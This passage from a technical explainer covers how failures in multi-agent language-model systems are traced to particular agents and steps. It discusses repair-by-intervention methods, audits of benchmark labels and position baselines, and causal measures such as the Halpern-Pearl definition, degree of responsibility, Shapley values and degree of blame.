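| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The success rates are percentages of reruns, not of failed tasks. Most failed tasks on the first two benchmarks had several trials, and DoVer tested an edit for each trial.

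Between 29% and 67% of the diagnoses were inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not follow the edited instruction. In one run, the edit told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article that linked to the paper the agents needed. The agent had no tool for this, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the references. The failed rerun therefore did not show whether the diagnosis was right. After the researchers gave the agent that tool and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

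A refuted diagnosis is more informative. In a question about train times, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, though the agent had already opened it. DoVer's edit instructed the agent to open the file. The agent did so, and the run still failed. But a refutation applies only to the edit DoVer tried, and a better-worded instruction at the same step might have worked.

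Intervening in the middle of a run seems to matter. Two comparison methods that act only at the end repaired none of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. One asked the model to criticise and rewrite the final answer, and the other gave the agents feedback and let them work for one more round.

### What does a successful repair show?

Some of DoVer's successes may be luck, because its main results do not include placebo replays. If a failed run has a 20% chance of succeeding whenever someone restarts it, an edit that does nothing will pass as "validated" about 10% of the time:

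3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A run with four trials, the average for the GAIA tasks from Who&When, has a 36% chance of at least one false validation.

It is hard to say how common such luck was in these experiments. In *Repair or Resample?*, failed web tasks rarely succeeded when the researchers simply restarted them. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, however, 15.4% of reruns succeeded without any repair, close to DoVer's 17.6%. The two figures come from different runs, so their difference does not measure the effect of DoVer's edits. Luck may have mattered more in mathematics, where the system failed only 214 of 2,400 problems on its first attempt and might have solved many of those on a second.

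Even when an edit causes the success, the original step may not have caused the failure. Suppose the researcher agent copies an outdated battery price, and an engineer edits the later instruction to the writer agent, telling it to check all prices with the manufacturer. The writer's original step contained no mistake, because it accurately used the notes it received. The report is now right because the edit added a check that the workflow never had.

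Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed run, which is one reason they measure repairs instead of agreement with labels. This is sensible for an engineer who wants a working system. To support a claim about the cause, however, the edit should correct only the suspected mistake, add no other help, and succeed more often than a placebo replay from the same step.

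### How reliable are the labels?

Ma and colleagues also reviewed the labels of the 29 GAIA runs in the hand-built part of Who&When and judged 14 of them uncertain. Some had more than one problem:

- In nine runs, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible point of failure.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
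- In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

On the 15 runs with clear labels, GPT-4o found the labelled step 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%. On the 14 runs with uncertain labels, the figures were 24% and 7%. Both groups are small, and the reviewers also relied on their own reading of the logs. But if about half of the labels are doubtful, a score of 50% could mean a method finds every clear error, or that it misses many of them and matches doubtful labels by luck.

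Two audits from October 2026 examined a different weakness, that a simple rule may predict the labels. Naagarajan and Streif had single agents handle airline and retail customers in a simulated service. On three sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the methods they tested did as well.

The rule works because of how the researchers labelled the runs. They used replay to look for a step after which the task became impossible. After each step, they applied the correct actions to the database and checked whether these could still produce the right final state. In most failed runs, the task stayed possible throughout, because the agent had done nothing irreversible and had just stopped too early, for example by passing the customer to a human. For these runs, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always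 at or near the end.

In another batch of runs from the same simulated service, replay confirmed a decisive step in 66 of 596 failures. It confirmed one in 36% of failures on airline tasks and 2% of failures on retail tasks. In a separate group of 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule for picking the step by its position was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random choice.

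The other 530 failures may still have had causes. The replay test looks for a point of no return, as TraceElephant's definition does. Under Who&When's definition, giving up could be a decisive error, since continuing with the right actions would have completed the task. The share of failures with a confirmed step also depends on the setting. It was 87% for another agent doing telecom support and 8% for one that repaired software.

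The second audit, Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), found clues in the text of Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When whose creators injected one error into each run. A simple classifier read the reasoning at each step, without seeing the task or any other step, and the most suspicious step was selected. This method found the labelled step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. A high score on these runs therefore doesn't show that a model compared the faulty step with anything else. The audit can't establish whether the mistakes are obvious from a single step or the injection left traces in the wording.

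In the first of these systems, the injection process also left all later steps without written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the correct answer in 310 of 311 runs. Judges trained on these labels learned to rely on this pattern and scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of models without this training fell by at most 9.

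AgenTracer trains on injected errors, which makes the position of each injected mistake certain. But any model trained this way may learn to recognise the injection instead of the mistake. Testing the model on failures that arose naturally, such as those in Who&When, is a good way to check for this.

### Methods that beat the simple rules

Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published Who&When scores with the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. They counted an advantage as clear if its 95% interval excluded zero. CORRECT is another published method:

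| Method | Systems | Right step | Best position rule | Clear advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Automatic | 51.6% | 15.9% | Yes |
| AgenTracer, with the answer | Automatic | 42.9% | 15.9% | Yes |
| CORRECT | Automatic | 38.1% | 15.9% | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | Automatic | 37.3% | 15.9% | Yes |
| Best in the original study | Automatic | 25.4% | 15.9% | No |
| CHIEF | Hand-built | 29.3% | 12.1% | Yes |
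| RAFFLES | Hand-built | 27.6% | 12.1% | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Hand-built | 20.7% | 12.1% | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-built | 17.2% | 12.1% | No |
| Best in the original study | Hand-built | 8.6% | 12.1% | No |

Guessing by position clearly cannot explain the best results. A stronger rule, which always names the second step, is right in about 26% of runs from the automatically designed systems, slightly better than the original study's best method but well below the specialised ones. AgenTracer's scores on these systems also suggest that it learned to recognise more than the marks of injected errors, although its advantage on the hand-built system could be due to chance.

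The same audit gave two ordinary language models wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked them to find the first wrong step. They were right 28% to 52% of the time, compared with about 18% to 23% for the best position rule. Most of these advantages remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Mathematics may be an easier case, because a reader can check each line against the ones before it without knowing how an agent would have responded to a correction.

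Models also have an advantage on natural failures. Xu and Gao used a benchmark called AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced by themselves. They compared GPT-4.1, which could read everything up to the current turn, with a classifier that saw only the words of that turn:

| Failures | GPT-4.1 | Classifier, current turn only |
|---|---|---|
| 108 injected errors | 48.1% | 65.7% |
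| 55 natural failures | 54.5% | 20.0% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The two tie overall only because about two thirds of the failures are injected. The kind of task may explain part of the difference, since all the programming failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from tool-use tasks. But GPT-4.1 was far better on natural failures, which are the kind an engineer debugging a real system faces.

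The choice of score can hide a similar advantage. In Aegis, a benchmark of multi-agent conversations, a model has to name every faulty agent. A rule that blames every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule. The rule earns partial credit because it includes the faulty agents, but an engineer who followed it would still have to inspect every agent.

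## What if several agents share in causing an outcome?

Methods that trace a failure to one agent and one step work poorly when the failure doesn't depend on any single agent. Suppose three agents separately recommend whether the council should buy electric buses or wait, and the workflow follows the majority. Waiting is right, but all three recommend buying. If an engineer corrects any one agent, the vote is still 2–1 for buying, so testing the agents one at a time would suggest that none of them caused the wrong decision.

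If only two of the three had recommended buying, correcting either one would have fixed the decision. The same test would then identify two causes, each seeming to account for the whole failure. The effects of the single corrections add up to 0 for the unanimous vote and 2 for the 2–1 vote, although correcting everyone improves the outcome by 1 in both cases. The 2–1 vote shows how several different edits can each repair the same run, as happened with DoVer. Beaumaster and Schrater's experiments showed that unanimous mistakes are not rare either.

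### What counts as an actual cause?

Lawyers call the test in these examples the but-for test: but for the suspected cause, the outcome would not have happened. Halpern and Pearl extend it by also asking what would have happened in changed circumstances. In their definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome E if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and E both happened.
2. The model's variables can be divided into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and the process leading from X to E, and W contains everything else. There are also alternative values x′ and w′ such that:
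   - (a) E does not happen if X = x′ and W = w′.
   - (b) E still happens if X = x and W = w′. This must remain true if only some of the variables in W change, and if any of the variables in Z stay at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. This prevents "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

In the 3–0 vote, let X be the first agent's vote and W the second agent's vote, with W changed to "wait". Correcting the first agent's vote now changes the decision, so (a) holds. Restoring the wrong vote gives a 2–1 majority for buying, so (b) holds too. The first agent's vote is therefore a cause, and so are the other two.

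Condition (b) matters when one potential cause takes effect before another can. Suppose two researcher agents look up the battery price and send the same wrong price, and the workflow uses whichever reply arrives first. Without the first reply, the workflow would have used the second, so the first reply made no difference under the but-for test. But if the second agent had sent nothing, the report would have depended on the first reply, which makes the first reply a cause. The same argument fails for the second reply because condition (b) is not met. If the first agent sends nothing and we hold "the workflow used the second reply" at its actual value, "no", the report contains no wrong price.

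This only works if the model has a variable for which reply the workflow used. Without one, the model gives no way to tell the two agents apart. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in another, and they think the right way to settle such disputes is to argue about which model is better. With agents, a good trace can often settle part of that argument by recording which reply the workflow used.

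### An objection from voting

The philosopher Jonathan Livengood pointed out that the definition gives strange results when there are more than two options. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses Livengood's example of a 17–2 election, but a smaller one shows the same problem. Four agents vote, the option with the most votes wins, and ties go to a person. Three agents vote to buy and one votes to wait. If these are the only options, the dissenter's vote is not a cause of the decision to buy.

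Suppose the agents could also vote to lease, though none of them does. If one of the three buyers had voted to lease, buying would still have won, with two votes against one each for the other options. If the dissenter had then switched to leasing too, the vote would have been a 2–2 tie. The decision to buy depends on the dissenter's vote in these circumstances, so the definition counts that vote as a cause. Agents can usually give many possible answers, so the definition would often count agents that disagreed with a decision as causes of it.

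Halpern's response, the modified definition, lets us hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Nobody voted to lease, so we can't consider circumstances in which someone did, and the dissenter's vote is not a cause. The first of the two price replies is still a cause, because we can hold "the workflow used the second reply" at "no".

A drawback of the modification is that no single agent's vote is now a cause in the 3–0 vote. Each pair of votes is a cause, and each vote is only "part of a cause". All versions of the definition agree when the but-for test finds a cause. Where they disagree, Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove one definition right, and argues only that a definition can be useful. Halpern (2008) had earlier tried a different repair in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, supplementing the structural equations with judgements about what is normal.

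### How large is each agent's share?

Chockler and Halpern turn the yes-or-no question into a matter of degree. An agent's degree of responsibility is:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's vote becomes decisive. Something that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In the 3–0 vote, one other agent has to switch first, so each agent has responsibility 1/2. In the 2–1 vote, k is 0 for both wrong voters, so each has responsibility 1. The responsibilities add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a total.

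The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, does divide a total. Imagine correcting the agents one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average improvement when its turn comes. Let v(S) be 1 if correcting the set of agents S makes the decision right, and 0 otherwise. For n agents:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over the sets S that exclude agent i

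In the 3–0 vote, correcting an agent changes the decision only if exactly one other agent has already been corrected. Two sets of corrected agents meet this condition, each with weight 1/6, so every agent gets 1/3. In the 2–1 vote, correcting either wrong voter first fixes the decision, so each of them gets 1/2 and the agent that was right gets 0.

The shares also depend on who read whom. Suppose the vote is 3–0 because the second and third agents read the first agent's answer and copied it. Correcting the first agent then corrects all three. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a similar example, in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. The voter with eight has responsibility 1, and the other has 1/2. The results for the three agents are:

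| Vote | Single corrections that work | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 wrong, agents vote separately | None | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| 2–1 wrong, agents vote separately | Either wrong voter | 1 for each wrong voter | 1/2 for each wrong voter |
| 3–0 wrong, second and third copy the first | First agent | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The same method works for steps instead of agents. In Shah's artificial test, a single agent took three steps, and a failure required mistakes at two of them. The estimated Shapley values for the steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

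### The choice of baseline, and the cost

A Shapley value compares an agent's action with an alternative, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In the table, the baseline is a correct answer. Suppose we instead rerun each agent on the same question, and that in the 3–0 case the first agent is right in 90% of reruns, the second in 50% and the third never. Rerunning all three then gives a right decision 45% of the time, and the first two agents each get a Shapley value of 0.225. The third gets 0, although it is the most reliably wrong, because its rerun makes the same mistake. The correct-answer baseline suits an engineer who is deciding which answers to correct, while the rerun baseline is better for finding out which agents were unlucky.

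Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, show this effect for the steps of a single agent, which was not a language model. The agent took 13 steps to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the steps were compared with a baseline of random moves, they all received similar credit, tapering off after the door was open. The researchers then used a baseline that always heads along the shortest path and ignores walls. Steps after the door received almost no credit, since this baseline would have made the same moves. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the earlier moves that the baseline would have got wrong.

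The other difficulty is the number of runs required. An exact calculation needs a result for every possible set of agents, and there are 8 sets for 3 agents, 1,024 for 10 and about a million for 20. Agents' outputs also vary randomly, so each set has to be run many times. At 50 runs per set, ten agents require 51,200 runs of the workflow. If the calculation covers steps instead of agents, a single run with 50 steps has more than 10¹⁵ possible sets.

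In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of sets. Li and colleagues use each sampled set to update the shares of all the steps at once. They mostly sample very small and very large sets, which have the largest weights in the formula. But in a task that required a long unbroken chain of correct actions, replacing a random set of actions almost always broke the chain, and the estimates became noisier as the chain grew.

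### Dividing an effect among later agents and events

The voting examples divide an outcome among agents that acted side by side. A different problem is to explain how much of an early action's effect came through other agents' responses and how much came through changes in the environment. In the earlier sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues split the 0.82 effect of changing the clinician's action at step 10 into 0.374 through later decisions and 0.446 through the patient's condition. Their method then divides each part further.

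To divide the first part, they use the agent-specific effects described earlier, in which only chosen agents respond to the new action while the others repeat what they actually did. Write E(AI) for the effect when only the AI program responds, and define E(clinician) and E(both) in the same way. With two agents, the program's Shapley value is:

φ(AI) = ½ × E(AI) + ½ × [E(both) − E(clinician)]

The two agents' Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, unlike their separate effects. In the example, the total effect was 0.82. About 27% of it came through the program's later recommendations, 19% through the clinician's own later decisions, and the remaining 54% through the patient's condition.

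The second part is divided among the patient's states at different steps, using uncertainty instead of Shapley values:

share of state k = 0.446 × (fall in variance from knowing the random inputs at step k) / (total variance)

The variance measures how much the state part of the effect varies across the counterfactual runs that fit the record. Nearly all of the 0.446 was attributed to the patient's state at step 13, so anyone who knew how step 13 would have turned out could predict the state part almost exactly.

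A high share is therefore not quite the same as a large effect. If the new treatment were certain to change the patient's condition at step 11, that step would get no share, even if the change determined everything afterwards, because its result would not be uncertain. If the whole process were predictable, the method could not divide the state part at all.

The method relies on the earlier assumptions of independent random inputs and noise monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single number. Their model also has every agent act on the same current state. In the bus workflow, each agent has its own context, so the state would have to include all the contexts. Even in their small delivery example, the language model's replies took more than 90% of the time needed to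 simulate one counterfactual run.

### Do some errors lead to others?

A failed run can contain several errors, and some may have caused others. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) look for such links between types of error, for example whether acting against its stated reasoning leads an agent to stop too early. They used two collections of annotated traces. TRAIL has 148 traces from research and programming tasks, with 19 types of error. MAST has 393 multi-agent conversations, with 13 types.

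EDGE proposes a link from type A to type B if the traces meet three conditions:

- When both errors occur in a run, A comes first at least 55% of the time.
- B is at least 5 percentage points more common in runs with A than in runs without it.
- At least three runs contain both.

A statistical procedure then removes links that add little to the overall fit or would create a cycle, leaving 13 candidate links for TRAIL and 23 for MAST. These links are still only associations, which a common cause such as a hard task could produce.

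The next stage tests each candidate link with an intervention. The researchers took runs in which A came before B and had GPT-4o rewrite the step containing A. The run continued from that step, with all tool outputs held at their original values. One model judge checked that A was gone, and another checked whether B still occurred. EDGE keeps a link if B disappears in more than 15% of the runs where the rewrite removed A. 12 of the 13 TRAIL links and 11 of the 23 MAST links passed.

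These tests are better evidence than the associations, but they have several weaknesses:

- The score compares each repaired run with the original run and not with a placebo replay. If B would be missing from 20% of reruns without any repair, a link with no effect would typically pass.
- One usable run was enough for a link to pass, and at least one TRAIL candidate had no more than that.
- MAST's conversations could not be restarted, so GPT-4o wrote imagined continuations. In about 70% of these, the judge could not assess the effect on B.

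The test keeps tool outputs fixed, so it measures a controlled direct effect through the agents' reasoning. If a bad search query causes a later error by returning the wrong pages, the test can miss the effect, because the agent still receives those pages after the query is repaired. Even a well-tested link describes types of error across many runs, so it does not show that A caused B in the run an engineer is looking at.

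EDGE also uses the links to help a model find errors. The model reads a trace together with the links and lists the errors it sees. If a link leads from a listed error to an unlisted one, EDGE then prompts the model to check for the unlisted one. The researchers score the lists with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real errors and reports few false ones. EDGE raised F1 in 22 of 24 comparisons in the main experiment. In a separate test, GPT-5's F1 rose from 50.8 to 53.0 on TRAIL's research tasks, from 43.1 to 63.3 on its programming tasks and from 31.5 to 35.9 on MAST.

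The original graph was built from the traces the models were tested on. But F1 also rose for both models in a test on traces left out of the graph, by 2.4 and 8.4 points on TRAIL and by 1.9 and 12.4 on MAST. The links were much less useful for locating errors. GPT-5 matched both the type and the location of an error only 1.6% of the time on the programming tasks, compared with 1.4% without EDGE.

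As with Zhao's graphs, better predictions are weak evidence that the links are causal. The researchers also ran the same procedure with random links. These are the F1 scores on TRAIL's research tasks:

| Model | No links | 12 random links | 12 tested links | All 19 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 24.1 | 25.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 25.8 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 23.3 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 33.3 |
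| Gemma-3-27B | 16.3 | 21.5 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| QwenLong-L1-32B | 12.4 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 26.6 |
| Average | 20.4 | 24.5 | 25.1 | 30.5 |

The last column adds seven links based only on associations. Random links gave about 4 of the 10 points gained on average, perhaps because the second prompt makes the model look again. The links that had passed the intervention test did only slightly better than random ones. Associations can be more useful than causes for this purpose, because an error that often accompanies another is worth checking for even if neither caused the other. The last column was not compared with 19 random links, so some of its advantage may come from having more links.

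### Why a causal share is not a verdict of fault

Suppose an orchestrator asks the researcher for the battery price of a bus model that the manufacturer has discontinued. The researcher opens the right price list but copies a number from the wrong row. Correcting only the instruction leaves the copying mistake, and correcting only the copying gives the right price for the discontinued model. As in the 3–0 vote, correcting either mistake alone does not fix the answer. The orchestrator and the researcher each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/2.

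These equal shares ignore what each agent could have known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for this by averaging an agent's responsibility over the situations it considers possible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

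Suppose the orchestrator had good reason to think there was only a 5% chance that the bus model was out of date, and expected the researcher to copy the price correctly. If the model was out of date, the instruction alone would spoil the result, so the orchestrator's responsibility would be 1. If not, it would be 0. The researcher could see that it was copying from the wrong row, and was 95% sure that the instruction was sound. If the instruction was sound, the researcher's responsibility would be 1, and otherwise 1/2. Then:

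orchestrator's blame = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

researcher's blame = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × ½ = 0.975

So two agents with equal causal shares get very different degrees of blame. The degree of blame also depends on whether we use what an agent believed or what it should have believed. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for the clinician in their example. If the clinician could not be expected to predict how the AI program would respond, they would bear 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

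Each share also depends on which candidate causes are considered. In Halpern and Pearl's definition, only variables whose values are determined within the causal model can be causes, and background conditions are taken as given. If an engineer had put the discontinued bus model in the orchestrator's standing instructions, and the causal model started with the orchestrator's message, the engineer's share of the failure would be zero.
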